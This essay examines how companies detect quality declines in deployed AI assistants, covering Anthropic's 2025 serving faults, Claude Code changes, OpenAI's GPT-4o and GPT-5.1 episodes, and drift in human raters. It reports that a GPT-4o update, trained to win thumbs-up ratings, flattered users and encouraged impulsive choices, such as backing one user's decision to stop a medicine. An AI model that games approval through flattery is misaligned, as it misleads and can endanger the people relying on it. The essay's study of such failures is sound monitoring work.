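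Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation until late in the month. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change. After the first repairs, user reports revealed that the third fault had also affected the model Opus 3. Anthropic added this finding to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12.

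An alarm on the average error rate would probably have missed the routing fault. Anthropic didn't publish error rates, but if misrouted requests had a 50% error rate and all others 20%, the fault would have added 0.24 points to the overall rate for most of August and 4.8 points in its worst hour, still within a tolerance of 5 points. A separate test for each type of server could have detected the fault, but only with extra labels, because a random sample of 100 requests a day would contain fewer than one misrouted request on average.

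Anthropic repaired the faults, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, which could reveal a routing error that a test on a separate, correctly configured server would miss.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

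The update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up.

Before release, the model did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that training had encouraged. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement, and it relied on the trial users' judgement instead. After the release, OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

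The repair was fast, probably because the fault affected everyone at once and was easy to recognise in a screenshot. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) mentions a user who reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. If that user had liked the answer and given it a thumbs-up, it would have counted as a success.

OpenAI has since added tests for excessive agreement. It also committed to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, give testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early.

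### Claude Code and ChatGPT in 2026

The three changes to Claude Code escaped detection for different reasons. Anthropic knew from its own tests that less reasoning made the tool slightly less capable, and accepted this because answers came much faster, but users preferred the better answers. A more sensitive test would not have helped here, because the company and its users disagreed about whether the speed was worth the loss in capability.

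The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The third change told Claude to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing found no problem. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

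Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version, and it plans a broad evaluation for every change to Claude Code's instructions. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually.

InfoQ (2026) describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 recorded actions. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the example suggests that counts of an assistant's actions can reveal a change without any labels. The counts can't establish that the change is harmful, since editing sooner is sometimes right.

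Word counts also helped OpenAI, as it describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff searched for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. After releasing a later model, they traced most of the uses to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. Training had rewarded goblin metaphors in that personality, and the habit had spread to the others. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. The habit was mostly harmless, but it shows why it helps to stratify by product setting as well as by topic.

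Companies sometimes release a model even though their tests detected a decline. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to make it briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 on HealthBench and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the benchmark's harder version. OpenAI also has a better judge available for Luna's answers, the stronger GPT-6 Sol that paying users get.

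*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) suggests that changes in how people used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may have contributed to complaints about it. The Codex team reported no single large fault. It blamed several small ones and "shifts in behavior over time", some of which new features had encouraged, including compaction, which condenses a long session so that it can continue. The quoted phrase probably refers to users, which would mean that people had started to work in ways that Codex handled less well.

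### What each signal can detect

| Signal | A changed model or server | New or harder questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, re-run daily | Yes, if they trigger the fault | No | Questions become unlike real use |
| User ratings and complaints | If users notice | If users notice | Users choose what to report |
| Counts of words or actions | If someone counts the right thing | Sometimes | The change may be harmless |
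| Judge scores on live traffic | Yes, except errors the judge shares | Only where the judge is reliable | The judge can change |
| Random human review | Yes | Yes | Cost, privacy and changing standards |

Re-running the same questions after an update gives a precise comparison. If an update lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%, a company using different questions before and after needs about 2,300 each time for an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a single check. With the same questions, only answers that switch between right and wrong affect the comparison. If 5.5% go from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, about 540 questions give the same chance of detection. But if the model stays the same and users bring harder problems, the score on these questions doesn't change.

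The company must also know which model produced each answer, and a name isn't enough to identify it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes July and August versions of the same models, which were used at the same time in different products. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the interface showed GPT-5.6 Sol while the underlying data listed a smaller model. A reply on behalf of OpenAI's team said that OpenAI may temporarily limit an account's access to some models because of its activity. If a monitor pools such answers under one name, a change in routing looks like a decline in the model.

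### People become harder to please

Human verdicts can change even when the assistant doesn't. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, a monitor set to report harm after a 5-point rise would raise a false alarm within three months.

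The same voters became stricter over time, even after controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. Choices between two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Arena's voters are volunteers with no written criteria, so trained graders may well drift less.

Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change measured on other fixed models from each model's results, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This correction is risky when users' questions change. If users bring harder problems, the fixed models also do worse, so the subtraction removes the decline that the company wants to detect. Asking people whether the current assistant beats an old version has the same defect, since both may fail on the new questions. A safer check is to mix old questions with their old answers into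 the graders' work, as an anchor set for the graders themselves.

### Who may read the conversations

Random review requires someone to read conversations that users may consider private. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may see users' conversations with Claude, especially those that users haven't reported. In 2025 these restrictions kept engineers from examining the problematic conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Reported conversations are easier to access, but they are a self-selected sample, like the hospital's complaints.

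Asking users for permission to review their conversations creates a similar bias. In the earlier example, the assistant's error rate rose from 18% to 22% as personal advice grew from 10% to 25% of its traffic. If half of the users allow review, but only a tenth of those who ask for advice do, the reviewed conversations have an error rate of 16.1% in January and 17.5% in June. The measured rise is then 1.4 percentage points instead of 4. Software can count the topics without showing anyone the text, so the company can reweight the results as in a stratified sample. This gives the correct figures if, within each topic, the assistant errs as often for people who refuse as for those who agree. The company would still need to ask many more advice-seekers to get enough labels.

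Published practice relies mostly on other signals. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes trials with users, expert testing and monitoring of early feedback, and Anthropic's two accounts describe evaluations, staff use and user reports. None of the three accounts describes people grading a random sample of live conversations, or an alarm with a stated false-alarm rate. Netflix's weekly human ratings of about 300 explanations come closer, but its raters read short texts from a recommendation system, which raises fewer privacy problems than reading what users confide to an assistant.
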